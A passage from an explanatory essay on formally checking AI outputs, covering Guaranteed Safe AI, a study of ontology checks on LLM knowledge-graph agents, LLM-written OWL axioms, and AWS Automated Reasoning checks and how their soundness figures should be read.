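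The two sides have since moved closer together. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who signed the letter against Fetzer, later wrote in the same magazine that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models". She adds that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements, meaning the software did what somebody had wrongly asked for. The blogger egdaylight quotes Leveson's column and links it to Smith's paper.

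### Guarantees relative to a world model

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose basing AI safety on guarantees of this kind. In their design, a *world model* describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces either a proof that the system meets the specification or a bound on the probability of a violation. Their definition makes the guarantee relative to the world model and requires that model to cover every future effect that matters for the specification.

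Checking a payment against the refund ontology can show whether it follows the rules, given the recorded facts. The check doesn't predict what happens afterwards, such as whether the customer will also reclaim the money through a credit card company. Dalrymple and colleagues want to verify outcomes, which is far more ambitious and requires a model that predicts them.

They discuss the objection that the world may be too complex to model well enough. Part of their answer is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If a proof covers n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the system meets its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, this lower bound is 99% for ten steps but only 37% for a thousand. The proof does not supply ε, so somebody has to estimate it from evidence about the world,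 and the guarantee is no better than that estimate.

They also argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems right, and it applies to ontologies too. An airline can read, debate and correct its axioms, which it can't do with whatever a language model has absorbed about refunds. But writing down an assumption doesn't make it more likely to be true unless somebody then checks it.

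Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. For example, engineers used a verification tool to rule out certain failures caused by bugs in the landing software of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. The tool did not prove that the landing would succeed, or even that the computer would not short-circuit. According to an analysis that Dickson cites, about half of Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

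In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues that the proposal moves the problem instead of solving it, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by a co-author of the proposal, concedes that the guarantees are about a model and that no model is perfect. But a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is right whether the actual figure is 20 or 45. If a model allows for everything that can really happen, a proof that covers everything the model allows also covers the real world, even if the model perhaps allows for much that can't happen. The reply also recommends a monitor, so that the system switches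 to a more cautious mode if observations depart from what the model allows.

The disagreement is therefore about how good a model people can build, which varies with the subject. A commenter on Dickson's post notes that supporters of formal verification have also proposed narrow guarantees, such as a machine that nobody can log into without the right credentials. Smith already thought that models work best where the relevant objects and relations are clearly defined in advance, as in a warehouse inventory. They are clearly defined when the question is whether the payment database contains a repayment for K7, but not when it is whether the customer is telling the truth.

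The airline could still build some of this caution into its rules by paying refunds automatically only when the flight records confirm a customer's statement that the airline cancelled. A customer could then no longer get a refund just by lying about who cancelled. But an honest customer whose cancellation is missing from the records would have to wait for a member of staff, and the airline could learn how often that happens only from real cases.

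## How often do ontology checks catch an agent's real mistakes?

A passed check is stronger evidence when the axioms rule out more of the errors that models actually make. Orzechowski and colleagues measured this in October 2026 for agents that answer questions from a knowledge graph, a database made of triples. The agent translates a question into SPARQL, the standard query language for such databases, runs the query and reports the result. The check then compares the query, and the data it matches, with an ontology.

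Three invented questions about Dublin illustrate the possible outcomes. In the ontology, only people can have birth dates and birthplaces. It has no term for population, although the data use one.

| Question | What the agent's query looks up | Result of the check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| When was Dublin founded? | Dublin's date of birth | Flag, because no city is a person | Caught error |
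| What is the population of Dublin? | Dublin's population | Flag, because the ontology doesn't declare "population" | False alarm |
| Who founded Dublin? | The people born in Dublin | Pass, because every type fits | Missed error |

The check adds little in the first case. The data contain no birth date for Dublin, so the query returns nothing, and the agent can see without an ontology that something is wrong. The third query is more dangerous because it returns a list of real people, and only someone who compares it with the question can tell that they are the wrong people.

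### Seven models and 210 questions

The main tests used UniProt, a public database of proteins, and 210 questions generated from seven templates. Seventy were simple lookups, and the other 140 required the agent to combine, filter or count things. Each question came with a correct query, whose result served as the right answer.

Seven models tried every question three times, for 4,410 attempts in total. The software could check 3,383 of them, and 15.5% of those were wrong. Without an ontology in the prompt, accuracy was about 96% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, 81% to 82% for three open models, 16% for Gemma-4-31B, and 2% for Qwen3-Coder, which rarely submitted an answer.

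The checks came from different types of ontology:

- The *curated* ontology is the one UniProt publishes, which the researchers used unchanged.
- The *data-derived* ontology is a program's summary of the data. It allows a combination of class and property if the combination occurs at least five times.
- Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the *LLM-written* ontologies from the same summary and a sample of the data. It might have remembered UniProt's published ontology, so it also wrote three from a *masked* summary, in which meaningless codes replaced the names.

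The researchers recorded their main hypotheses and statistical tests before running any test question, so they could not choose them to suit the results. However, the hypotheses about checks concern errors that the researchers inserted themselves, so the rates below for real answers are exploratory.

### Results on real answers

The table includes two checks that need no ontology. One flags any query that returns nothing. The other uses the agent's own model as a judge, which reads the question, the query, the results and the answer.

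| Check | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers flagged | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated ontology | 18.9% | 16.8% | 17.1% |
| Data-derived ontology | 8.2% | 3.5% | 29.9% |
| Masked LLM-written ontologies | 5.0% | 1.8% | about 34% |
| Empty result | 2.5% | 0.1% | 81.3% |
| LLM judge | 40.3% | 16.2% | 31.3% |

The curated check raised about 580 flags, of which about 100 were on wrong answers. Random flags would have been right 15.5% of the time, because 15.5% of the answers were wrong. The curated check beat random flags by 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.3 to 6.3, so it may have no advantage. The data-derived and masked ontologies produced more reliable flags, but each missed more than 90% of the wrong answers.

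Adding the data-derived check to the curated one hardly helped, catching three more wrong answers but also flagging 28 more correct ones.

### How much a flag tells you

The share of flags that are right depends on how often the model is wrong, as well as on the check. Let w be the share of answers that are wrong, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate. Then the share of flags that are right is

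c·w / (c·w + f·(1 − w)).

If 250 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the curated check flags about 47 of the wrong answers (18.9%) and 126 of the 750 correct ones (16.8%). About 27% of the flagged answers are therefore wrong, compared with 25% if answers were flagged at random. A pass is equally uninformative, raising the probability that an answer is correct from 75% to about 75.5%.

If the model is right 95% of the time, 50 of every 1,000 answers are wrong. The check flags about nine of those, along with 160 correct answers, so fewer than 6% of the flagged answers are wrong.

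| Check | Flags that are right if 25% of answers are wrong | If 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random flags | 25% | 5% |
| Curated ontology | 27% | 6% |
| Data-derived ontology | 44% | 11% |
| LLM judge | 45% | 12% |

The figures in the last column hold only if the catch and false-alarm rates stay the same for a better model, and those rates may get worse. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the curated check caught 7.1% of wrong answers and flagged 17.4% of correct ones. At those rates, if 5% of answers were wrong, only about 2% of flagged answers would be wrong, compared with 5% if answers were flagged at random. But the 7.1% is uncertain, because Sonnet gave fewer than 30 wrong answers and the check caught about two of them.

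False alarms therefore become a bigger problem as models improve, because there are more correct answers to flag by mistake and fewer errors to find. Orzechowski and colleagues compare this with software engineering at Google, where bug-finding tools have to keep effective false positives below 10% to keep developers' trust. By comparison, 83% of the curated check's flags on real answers were false alarms.

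### Why artificial faults make the checks look better

The researchers also inserted faults into correct queries, and 9,753 of them changed the answer. The curated check caught 60.1% of these, more than three times its rate on real errors. The data-derived check caught 75.6%, about nine times its rate on real errors. Detection rates varied greatly by type of fault.

| Artificial fault | Queries that return nothing | Caught by the curated ontology | Caught by the data-derived ontology |
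|---|---|---|---|
| Invented identifier | 80.5% | 77.4% | 77.5% |
| Swap for an item of another type | 80.0% | 55.3% | 78.4% |
| Swap for a constant of the same type | 46.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% |
| Change of meaning | 41.2% | 0% | 0% |

A change of meaning keeps the form of the query but changes what it retrieves, for example the largest value instead of the smallest. The masked LLM-written ontologies caught none of these changes either, which is to be expected from type constraints. A query for an airline's largest refund uses the same classes and relations as one for its smallest, so no axiom about types can distinguish them.

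The checks look better on artificial faults than on real errors, mainly because most artificial faults break the query so badly that it returns nothing. Flagging empty results caught 79.2% of these faults with no false alarms, more than any one ontology caught. On real answers, the same rule caught only 2.5% of errors because nearly all the models' wrong queries returned plausible results. An agent that gets an empty result can usually see the problem and try again before it answers, so such errors probably rarely reach the check.

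The faults also favour the data-derived ontology, because the researchers chose the type swaps using its record of which classes and properties occur together. Nearly every swap therefore produced a combination that this ontology excludes. This matters for one of the preregistered comparisons, in which the data-derived check caught 22.3 percentage points more of the type swaps than the curated check and flagged 8.6 points fewer correct queries. For swaps between closely related items, the difference in catches was too small to establish. The other preregistered comparison doesn't depend on the choice of faults because it covers only correct queries, of which the curated ontology flagged 15.7 points more than the masked LLM-written ontologies did.

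Two annotators examined 64 wrong answers that no check had flagged, drawn evenly from UniProt and three other public graphs, and agreed on the type of error in 41. In 21 of these, the query followed the wrong path through the graph, such as by looking for Dublin's founders among people born there. In another 13, it used the wrong filter or scope. The annotators judged that checking types could have caught almost none of the missed errors, even with a correct ontology. Improving an ontology can reduce false alarms, but it would probably not catch many more errors of these kinds.

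The same gap appears in other work on error detection. In *DetailVerifyBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to mark the false words in long image descriptions. Gemini 3 Pro scored an F1 of 0.64 on errors that another model had inserted and 0.10 on errors in real descriptions, even though the researchers had removed inserted errors that a model could detect without seeing the image. In *Mycelium*, a review of tests for hallucination detectors, Belikova and Rykov (2026) argue that how a test obtains its errors limits how far a detector's score applies to other errors. An airline should therefore test its refund agent's checks on mistakes from real customer messages, not just on deliberately altered facts.

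### Where the false alarms come from

To find the causes, Orzechowski and colleagues switched on the curated ontology's axioms in stages. Checks of class membership alone caught 3.1% of wrong answers and flagged 0.6% of correct ones. Adding domain and range axioms raised these figures to 8.0% and 8.8%. Requiring the ontology to declare every term in a query raised them to the full 18.9% and 16.8%.

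The requirement to declare terms caused the most false alarms but also caught the most errors. Flags from this requirement and from class membership were right 8.0 percentage points more often than random flags, while flags from domain and range axioms were right no more often than random ones.

The annotators also examined 32 correct answers that the curated check had flagged in the same four graphs, and agreed on the cause in 28 cases. In 17, the ontology did not declare a term that the query used. The refund ontology has the same weakness, since it has no relation for dates. If the airline's database records when each cancellation happened, the check would flag a correct query for the date of K7's cancellation.

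The other 11 false alarms came from the closed-world reading, which counts a missing type as an error. Disjointness axioms, which are very important to an OWL consistency check, flagged no answer here that another axiom hadn't already flagged. This was true of both the seven disjoint pairs in the curated ontology and the 73 to 759 pairs in each masked LLM-written one. The closed-world reading probably explains this too, because a program that already rejects everything not recorded as a person doesn't need an axiom saying that no city is a person.

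### When an ontology conflicts with its own data

Some false alarms are unavoidable because the published ontology does not fit the database it describes. All the curated ontologies compared in detail had this problem, though in different ways.

In UniProt, some conflicts are outright contradictions. The ontology declares that the property *maximum* takes floating-point numbers, but all 139 of its values are integers, which OWL treats as a different kind of value. The ontology also allows five other properties only one value per item, but some items have two. This affects 82 entries for one of these properties and 3,859 citations for the other four.

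The ontology of Rhea, a database of biochemical reactions, omits four properties that appear in the data between 15,032 and 90,295 times each. For the six models that gave enough correct answers to measure, the curated check flagged between 23% and 63% of those answers.

The third case is a graph of nearly a billion triples, where most of the problems come from mismatched names. In 94.2% of the triples, at least one identifier differs from the ontology's, usually because somebody renamed a term. The curated check flagged between 56% and 73% of the same six models' correct answers. An expert then spent three hours matching 115 terms to the names in the data, after which the check flagged between 70% and 85% of the correct answers. The researchers don't explain the increase, but once a term is matched, the program can apply axioms that it previously had to skip. Because the graph is private,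 nobody outside the project can reproduce these figures.

In Wikidata, an encyclopaedic database that anyone can edit, a few mistakes can spread far. Doğan and Patel-Schneider (2024), in *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata*, counted about 10 million cases in which an item or class belonged to two classes that Wikidata declares disjoint. They traced the violations among classes to 14,480 classes from which the others inherit the problem. Most of these concern genes, which Wikidata treats as both abstract sequences of information and physical molecules. Wikidata could clear the violations in 10,656 of the 14,480 classes by no longer classifying genes as abstract.

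In other cases the axiom itself is false. Wikidata divides vehicles into land vehicles, watercraft, aircraft and spacecraft, with an axiom that these classes never overlap. But a seaplane is both a watercraft and an aircraft, and a check based on this axiom would reject that true statement. Confusion between classes and individual things is also common. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy* (2025) cites research that found a vast number of Wikidata entries treated as both.

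An airline can find many such problems before it deploys a check by running it on existing bookings and on queries known to be correct, then examining every flag. Orzechowski and colleagues recommend that database publishers do something similar by comparing each new release of an ontology with an automatically generated summary of the data.

### What happens after a flag

In the experiment, a flag gave the agent one more attempt rather than blocking the answer, with a message about the axiom and the part of the query that broke it. After flags from the curated check, the agents fixed 28 wrong answers, or 28.3% of the wrong answers flagged. They also changed five correct answers to wrong ones, or 1.0% of the correct answers flagged. The false alarms did little harm to accuracy, but the net gain was also small, at 23 answers out of 3,383, or less than one percentage point. The agents made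 about 20 retries for every answer they fixed, and a typical retry used about 66,000 tokens and took about 46 seconds.

Some of the gain came from trying again. When the message was only "Please re-check your answer", the agents corrected 20.2% of the flagged wrong answers and changed 0.2% of the flagged correct ones to wrong answers. The difference in accuracy between the two messages was too small to detect.

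The LLM judge found more than twice as many errors as the curated ontology, with about the same false-alarm rate. But acting on its flags made the agents less accurate, because they fixed 40 wrong answers and made 83 correct ones wrong. Since the false-alarm rates were similar, the difference from the curated check lies mostly in how the agents responded to the flags, possibly because the judge gives a plausible argument that the answer itself is wrong, while a complaint about an undeclared term is easier to ignore. Tests with artificial faults also overstate the judge's performance. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 judged such faults, each caught about 98%, including all 41 changes of meaning they examined.

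Hong, Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern for SQL, the usual query language for tables, in *ErrorLLM* (2026). In a pilot experiment, only 3% of wrong queries caused an error message when run. Asking a language model to review and correct the queries raised accuracy from 55.9% to 58.2% when GPT-4o had written them, but lowered it from 71.4% to 61.3% when a stronger system had written them, partly because more of the stronger system's queries were already correct and could be made wrong.

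These results are for an agent that can reconsider a flagged action. If flags blocked actions instead, false alarms would stop about one correct action in six, given the curated check's false-alarm rate on UniProt.

### Other questions and other databases

All 210 questions came from seven fixed templates, and people may ask different things, so the researchers also tried 170 questions about UniProt written by people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered 11.8% of them correctly. The curated check caught 34.3% of its wrong answers and flagged 11.7% of its correct ones, and its flags were right 8.7 percentage points more often than random flags. On 101 human-written questions about Rhea, the check did no better than chance, catching 41.8% of wrong answers and flagging 41.7% of correct ones. Both tests had few correct answers, so the rates at which the check flagged them are rough.

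The effect of retries also varied between databases. Developers might reasonably put the data-derived ontology in the agent's prompt and use the curated one as the check. In this setup, one retry raised the accuracy of the open model Qwen3.8 by 1.6 percentage points on UniProt but lowered it by 3.8 points on a database about a company.

The firm statistical conclusions apply only to UniProt and its fixed questions and faults. Every agent in the study queried a database, whereas the refund agent has to extract facts from emails, where the mix of errors could be different. An ontology that an airline writes for its own checks may also fit its data better than one that biologists published for general use.

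### An earlier, more favourable result

Dean Allemang and Juan Sequeda reported much better results in 2024. Their program checked a model's queries against an ontology and sent those that broke a rule back to the model for repair. With this check, the system answered 72% of questions correctly, returned "I don't know" for another 8% and got 20% wrong.

The questions came from *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs* (Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob, 2023), which has 43 questions about an insurance database with 13 tables. GPT-4 answered 16.7% correctly when it wrote SQL for the original tables, and 54.2% when it had an ontology in its prompt and wrote SPARQL for a knowledge graph. The check and repairs therefore seem to have added about 18 percentage points.

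Two features of the benchmark suit an ontology check. Without the check, GPT-4 was wrong almost half the time, so even random flags would often have been right. Software also builds the graph from the insurance tables, using the researchers' mappings to the ontology's classes and properties, so a correct query should never need an undeclared term, which was the most common cause of the false alarms that the annotators examined.

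Orzechowski and colleagues applied the published rules to their UniProt answers. The eight rules flagged 87.8% of wrong answers and 90.2% of correct ones, so a flagged answer was slightly less likely to be wrong than one picked at random. The first six rules alone did better, flagging 34.8% of wrong answers and 22.1% of correct ones. The agents could not retry after these flags, so the test doesn't show how the rules would have affected accuracy on UniProt. It does show that rules that work well on a graph built from its ontology can be almost useless on a graph developed separately from its ontology.

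### When a language model writes the axioms

Writing an ontology by hand is slow. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote each UniProt ontology for less than a dollar, but the results varied between drafts. Of three drafts based on the same unmasked summary, two caught 6.7% and 8.6% of real wrong answers. The third caught 43.4% but also flagged 24.3% of correct answers.

The choice of model matters even more. On correct queries from the artificial tests, ontologies written by Claude Opus 5.5 raised false alarms 10.3% of the time on average, compared with 59.5% for those by DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 61.0% for those by Qwen3.8-27B. An airline that has a model draft its ontology should test each draft, even if an earlier draft by the same model worked well.

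Goyal, Kamath and Shyam Sunder, three researchers at Siemens, looked at the axioms themselves. In *Automating AI Risk Profiling with LLM-Engineered OWL Axioms and Reasoning*, a 2026 workshop paper, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet translate a company's rules about AI risks into OWL. One rule is that a system that uses an AI model and produces text carries a risk of hallucination. The researchers found five types of defect in the resulting axioms.

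| Defect | What the model did | How the defect came to light |
|---|---|---|
| One name for two things | Used the same name for a class of systems and for a single hazard | The reasoner rejected the ontology as inconsistent |
| Wrong address | Misspelt the address of another ontology, which then failed to load without warning | An ontology editor could not import it |
| Wrong conclusion | Wrote an axiom that made a chatbot a type of hazard instead of a system with a hazard | The reasoner drew this conclusion about a test case |
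| Type too general | Labelled a chatbot's output as a "modality" rather than as text | A rule that should have applied did not |
| Everything in one file | Mixed general axioms with data about one project | The database software could not reason with them properly |

The abstract states that only a formal reasoner can detect four of the five mistakes. The paper's table supports a weaker claim, that four of them are not visible in the text of the axioms. According to the table, the reasoner detected only two, the double use of a name and the wrong conclusion, and detecting the wrong conclusion also required a test case. When the type was too general, the reasoner worked correctly but derived nothing, so noticing the mistake required someone who knew that the hallucination rule should have applied.

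Every axiom needed at least one correction, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024 and newer models may make fewer of these mistakes. After the corrections, 15 representative axioms gave the same results as an expert in two test cases, a fictional HR chatbot and a real voice assistant. Two cases are too few to test 50 axioms thoroughly, because a rule that wrongly fails to apply gives the same result as a rule that isn't relevant to the case.

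## What does a soundness rate above 99% mean in a commercial checker?

Since August 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, has sold Automated Reasoning checks, a service that tests a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy. Language models turn the policy into axioms and each answer into claims, and a solver tests the claims against the axioms. An, Bayless and colleagues, nearly all of whom work for AWS, explain how the service works in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* and report a soundness rate above 99%. The paper revises a preprint that Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) published under the same title.

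### From a policy document to a verdict

The service first splits the policy document into passages. For each passage, a language model writes variables and rules in SMT-LIB, a standard input language for SMT solvers. If the solver can't read them, the language model receives the error and tries again. The service then merges variables whose descriptions mean nearly the same thing and renames variables that have the same name but different meanings. The result is called a policy model.

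A variable can be true or false, a number, or one value from a fixed list. This is simpler than the refund ontology because there are no bookings or parties, only properties of the case in question, and the rules can't use "for every" or "there is". An airline might have a variable *canceller* with the values AIRLINE and PASSENGER. A variable has exactly one value, so the airline and the passenger can't both be the canceller. Such a list can be wrong in the same way as a false disjointness axiom. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* warns against making "veteran" and "teacher" two values of one variable, because a person can be both.

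Each variable also has an English description, which AWS considers the most important factor in translating answers accurately. For example, if service is measured in months in a parental leave rule, the description should include an instruction for the translating model to convert "2 years" to 24.

When the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the exchange into premises P and a conclusion C. If a customer asks, "The airline cancelled my flight. Can I have a refund?" and the chatbot says yes, P is that the airline cancelled and C is that a refund is due. With M for the policy model, the service gives one of seven verdicts, testing the conditions in this order:

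| Verdict | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| TooComplex | The text or its translation is too long | The service can't process it |
| TranslationAmbiguous | Too few translations agree | The models read the text differently |
| NoTranslations | No variables fit the text | The policy model doesn't cover it |
| Impossible | M ⊨ ¬P | The premises contradict the policy |
| Invalid | M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C | Given the premises, the answer is false |
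| Valid | M ∧ P ⊨ C | Given the premises, the answer is true |
| Satisfiable | Neither C nor ¬C follows | The answer may be true or false |

Impossible has to come before Valid because a contradiction entails everything. If the rules contradict one another, every translated answer comes out as Impossible.

Only Valid counts as an approval, so the service requires entailment rather than consistency. But the verdict covers only what the models managed to translate. In AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the example is "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note", which might be Valid if no variable records whether a note is fake. The service lists untranslated parts separately, and a developer who reads only the word "Valid" will miss them. The service also doesn't block anything itself. It returns its findings, and the developer's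 software decides what to do with the answer. (AWS Greenlight, a product from December 2026 that Pogorelec (2026) describes in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, does block agents' tool calls.)

### Three translations of one answer

A wrong translation can make the checker label a false answer Valid, so three language models translate each answer independently. For each pair of premises P and conclusion C they produce, the solver counts the translations that entail "if P, then C" without making P impossible. The pair's confidence score is that count divided by three. The solver compares meanings rather than symbols, so it treats "age > 65" and "not age ≤ 65" as equivalent.

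Suppose two models translate an answer as "the visitor may not enter" and a third translates it as "the visitor may enter". The two versions score 2/3 and 1/3. Both scores are below the default threshold of 3/3, so the checker returns TranslationAmbiguous and shows the developer both versions and a case in which they differ. LINC, described earlier, also makes several translations, but it votes on the prover's verdicts. Comparing the translations themselves exposes cases where two of them produce the same verdict for different reasons.

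Agreement does not guarantee correctness. In the legal tests by Li and colleagues, a model often repeated the same misreading, and different models can also share one. Clark and Katz list systems that use other methods, such as translating the formula back into English and comparing the result with the source.

### The park-admission example

An and colleagues illustrate the service with an invented park. Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off, but any discount carries a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half of the fee in credits, which are worth $1 each, cost $0.60 and come in fives. Anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off. A 10% tax applies to "the final expense".

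A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season, and a chatbot says no.

| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the senior discount | $22.50 (40% off) | $28.125 (25% off) |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Cash paid towards the fee | $32.50 | $23.125 |
| Price of the credits | – | $9.00 |
| Total before tax | $32.50 | $32.125 |
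| Total with 10% tax | **$35.75** | **$35.34** |

The visitor is 35 cents short without credits and has six cents left over with them. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, used as judges, both rated the chatbot's answer valid. Opus assumed that credits would make the visit more expensive by reducing the discount. The service returned Satisfiable and gave two scenarios, with the visitor getting in in only one of them.

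A person would say that the chatbot was wrong, because the visitor is free to buy credits. The service can't reach that verdict because its rules can't express "there is some number of credits that would be enough". It treats the number as unknown, which is still enough for it to withhold approval.

The verdict also depends on how the tax clause is read. If the tax applied to the fee of $38.125 instead of to what the visitor spends, the visit with credits would cost $35.94. Neither way of paying would then fit the budget, so the chatbot's "no" would be Valid.

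### The main test

For their main test, An and colleagues used 391 questions from ConditionalQA, a public dataset about 59 policy documents in which many answers hold only under stated conditions. Of these, 377 had a correct answer and 14 had no answer in the document. The researchers made another 172 items by altering correct answers to remove a necessary condition, reverse a claim or merge contradictory conditions. The service should approve 377 of the resulting 563 items. Each item was run three times, for 1,689 decisions. Nobody vetted the policy models beforehand.

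The results below are for the strictest setting, in which all three translations have to agree. "Wrong" includes incomplete answers and answers without support in the document.

| | Approved | Not approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 169 | 962 | 1,131 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 548 | 558 |

All the headline figures come from these four counts:

| Measure | Question | Calculation | Result |
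|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness rate | What share of all decisions were not wrong approvals? | 1 − 10/1,689 | 99.4% |
| Precision | What share of approved answers were correct? | 169/179 | 94.4% |
| Recall | What share of correct answers did the service approve? | 169/1,131 | 14.9% |
| Accuracy | What share of all decisions were right? | (169 + 548)/1,689 | 42.4% |

About one approved answer in 18 was wrong despite the 99.4% soundness rate, so that rate isn't the share of approved answers that are correct. It also differs from soundness in logic, which concerns only the solver's inferences and not the translation.

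A checker that approves nothing has a soundness rate of 100%, because it makes no wrong approvals, but it is useless. The rate also depends on how often the chatbot is right. The soundness rate is 100% minus the percentage of all answers that are both wrong and approved. If a chatbot is right 99% of the time, a checker that approves everything has a soundness rate of 99%. In Amazon's test, where a third of the answers were wrong, that checker would score 67%.

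In this test, the service approved 14.9% of correct answers and 1.8% of wrong ones, so it was about eight times as likely to approve a correct answer as a wrong one. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time and these rates stay the same, 99.4% of approved answers will be correct. The lack of an approval was only weak evidence that an answer was wrong. Of the 1,510 answers that the service did not approve, 64% were correct, compared with 67% of all answers.

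Two features of the test limit what the figures show. The three runs of an item are not independent, so the ten wrong approvals could come from as few as four items. The researchers also produced most of the wrong answers mechanically. An and colleagues acknowledge that such alterations may not resemble language models' real mistakes, and leave a test on natural errors to future work. Orzechowski and colleagues found that ontology checks caught several times as many inserted faults as real errors, and the same could happen here.

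### Amazon's defence, and the alternatives

An and colleagues accept that their measure rewards abstention, so they also report recall. They chose the measure because their customers run chatbots that handle thousands of requests a day and want to know how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval. If a chatbot wrongly promises an interest-free loan, the harm is immediate. But an answer that is not approved can be sent back to the chatbot for revision or passed to a member of staff.

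This priority makes sense for a bank or an airline, but the number of wrong approvals and unapproved answers can still be large. One airline handles 100,000 rebookings a day, according to an AWS executive in Faye (2026), *AWS executives*. At that volume, the results of Amazon's test would mean about 590 wrong approvals and 89,000 unapproved answers a day. Both numbers would be lower for a chatbot that made fewer mistakes than the test answers contain. Precision is the more relevant figure for a customer reading an approved answer.

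Whether the caution is worth its drawbacks depends on the alternatives. Amazon compared the service with other checkers and with LLM judges, which read the policy and the answer and give a verdict directly.

| Method | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Approvals that were wrong | Soundness rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's service, three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 5.6% | 99.4% |
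| Amazon's service, one translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% | 98.4% |
| Three LLM judges agree | 366 | 30 | 7.6% | 98.2% |
| One LLM judge with extended reasoning | 622 | 49 | 7.3% | 97.1% |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 1.3% | 99.9% |

With a single translation, the service did about as well as three agreeing judges. Requiring three translations to agree removed 17 wrong approvals, but also 148 right ones. If the service had withdrawn approvals at random until 179 were left, about 14 of those would have been wrong, compared with ten when three translations had to agree. So most of the improvement in the soundness rate came from giving fewer approvals, and only a small part from telling good translations from bad ones.

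The formal rules seem to be useful even without the solver. In a slightly smaller run, Amazon gave three judges the rules from the policy model instead of the document. Wrong approvals fell from 26 to 18, and correct approvals fell from 304 to 259. With the rules, precision was 93.5%, close to the service's own, and recall was 24.7%. The judges with extended reasoning used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, and newer models may do better.

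LINC has a higher soundness rate than Amazon's service, but it failed to produce a usable translation in 696 of the 1,689 cases, compared with five for Amazon's service. An and colleagues rank methods with soundness above 99% by recall, which puts their own service first.

A simple calculation tests their argument about how much each kind of error matters. Suppose a wrong approval is k times as bad as failing to approve a correct answer. Amazon's service approves 39 fewer wrong answers than the judge with extended reasoning, but also 453 fewer right ones, so it is the better of the two if k is above 11.6. But LINC is better than Amazon's service once k is above 10.4, and from about 17 even approving nothing is better. On these counts, no value of k makes Amazon's service the best choice, though two more wrong approvals by LINC would change that result. The calculation also leaves out what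 happens to an answer after the service declines to approve it.

AWS advertises the service in different terms. *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) promises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", and *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) adds "provable assurance". Neither explains how the 99% was measured. AWS still used the figure in June 2026, in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney*. In the main test, accuracy in the usual sense was 42.4%, and the checker detected 14.9% of correct responses. Only the soundness rate comes near 99%. AWS may have meant another test, and a single favourable result would make "up to" true, but a buyer who reads the phrase in its ordinary sense will expect the checker to detect far more correct responses than it did in the main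 test.

Amazon has not released its extended version of the dataset, so outsiders can't repeat the test, and no independent measurement of the service seems to exist. ITPro's *AWS wants to drastically cut down AI hallucinations* reports an expert's opinion rather than a test. When AWS previewed the service in 2024, Peter van der Putten, head of the AI lab at the software company Pegasystems, said it would not solve the problem of hallucinations.

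### What human vetting changes

Unlike LINC, which translates the background text again for every question, Amazon's service translates the policy once and keeps the result, so people can correct the rules before any customer relies on them. An and colleagues tried this with the airline Ryanair's refund policy. They compared the language model's original policy model with a version that people had revised over several hours.

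| | Correct answers approved (of 44) | Wrong answers approved (of 18) | Soundness rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before vetting | 11 | 2 | 96.8% | 25.0% |
| After vetting | 20 | 0 | 100% | 45.5% |

The gain in recall is the more convincing result. The rise in soundness comes from two answers. The service made no wrong approvals in 62 decisions, but its true rate of wrong approvals could still be almost 5%. The reviewers also ran some of the test questions while revising the rules, and only about a third of the questions were new to the finished version. Even after vetting, the service failed to approve more than half of the correct answers, and its accuracy was 61.3%.

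Some of the problems were in the policy itself. Under the policy, passengers may be entitled to a refund if their departure "is delayed by at least 5 hours". It doesn't specify whether this applies to someone who waited and then took the flight, although it is explicit about this in other cases. A language model that formalises the clause has to pick one interpretation. The policy also leaves open what happens if a death occurs on the day of travel rather than before it.

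Other problems arose because the exceptions are in a different part of the document from the rule. Near the beginning, the policy says that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated get no refund. Later it lists exceptions, such as passengers whom the airline refused to let board. The language model wrote both as strict rules:

- If the flight operated and the passenger didn't travel, no refund is due.
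- If the airline denied the passenger boarding, a refund is due.

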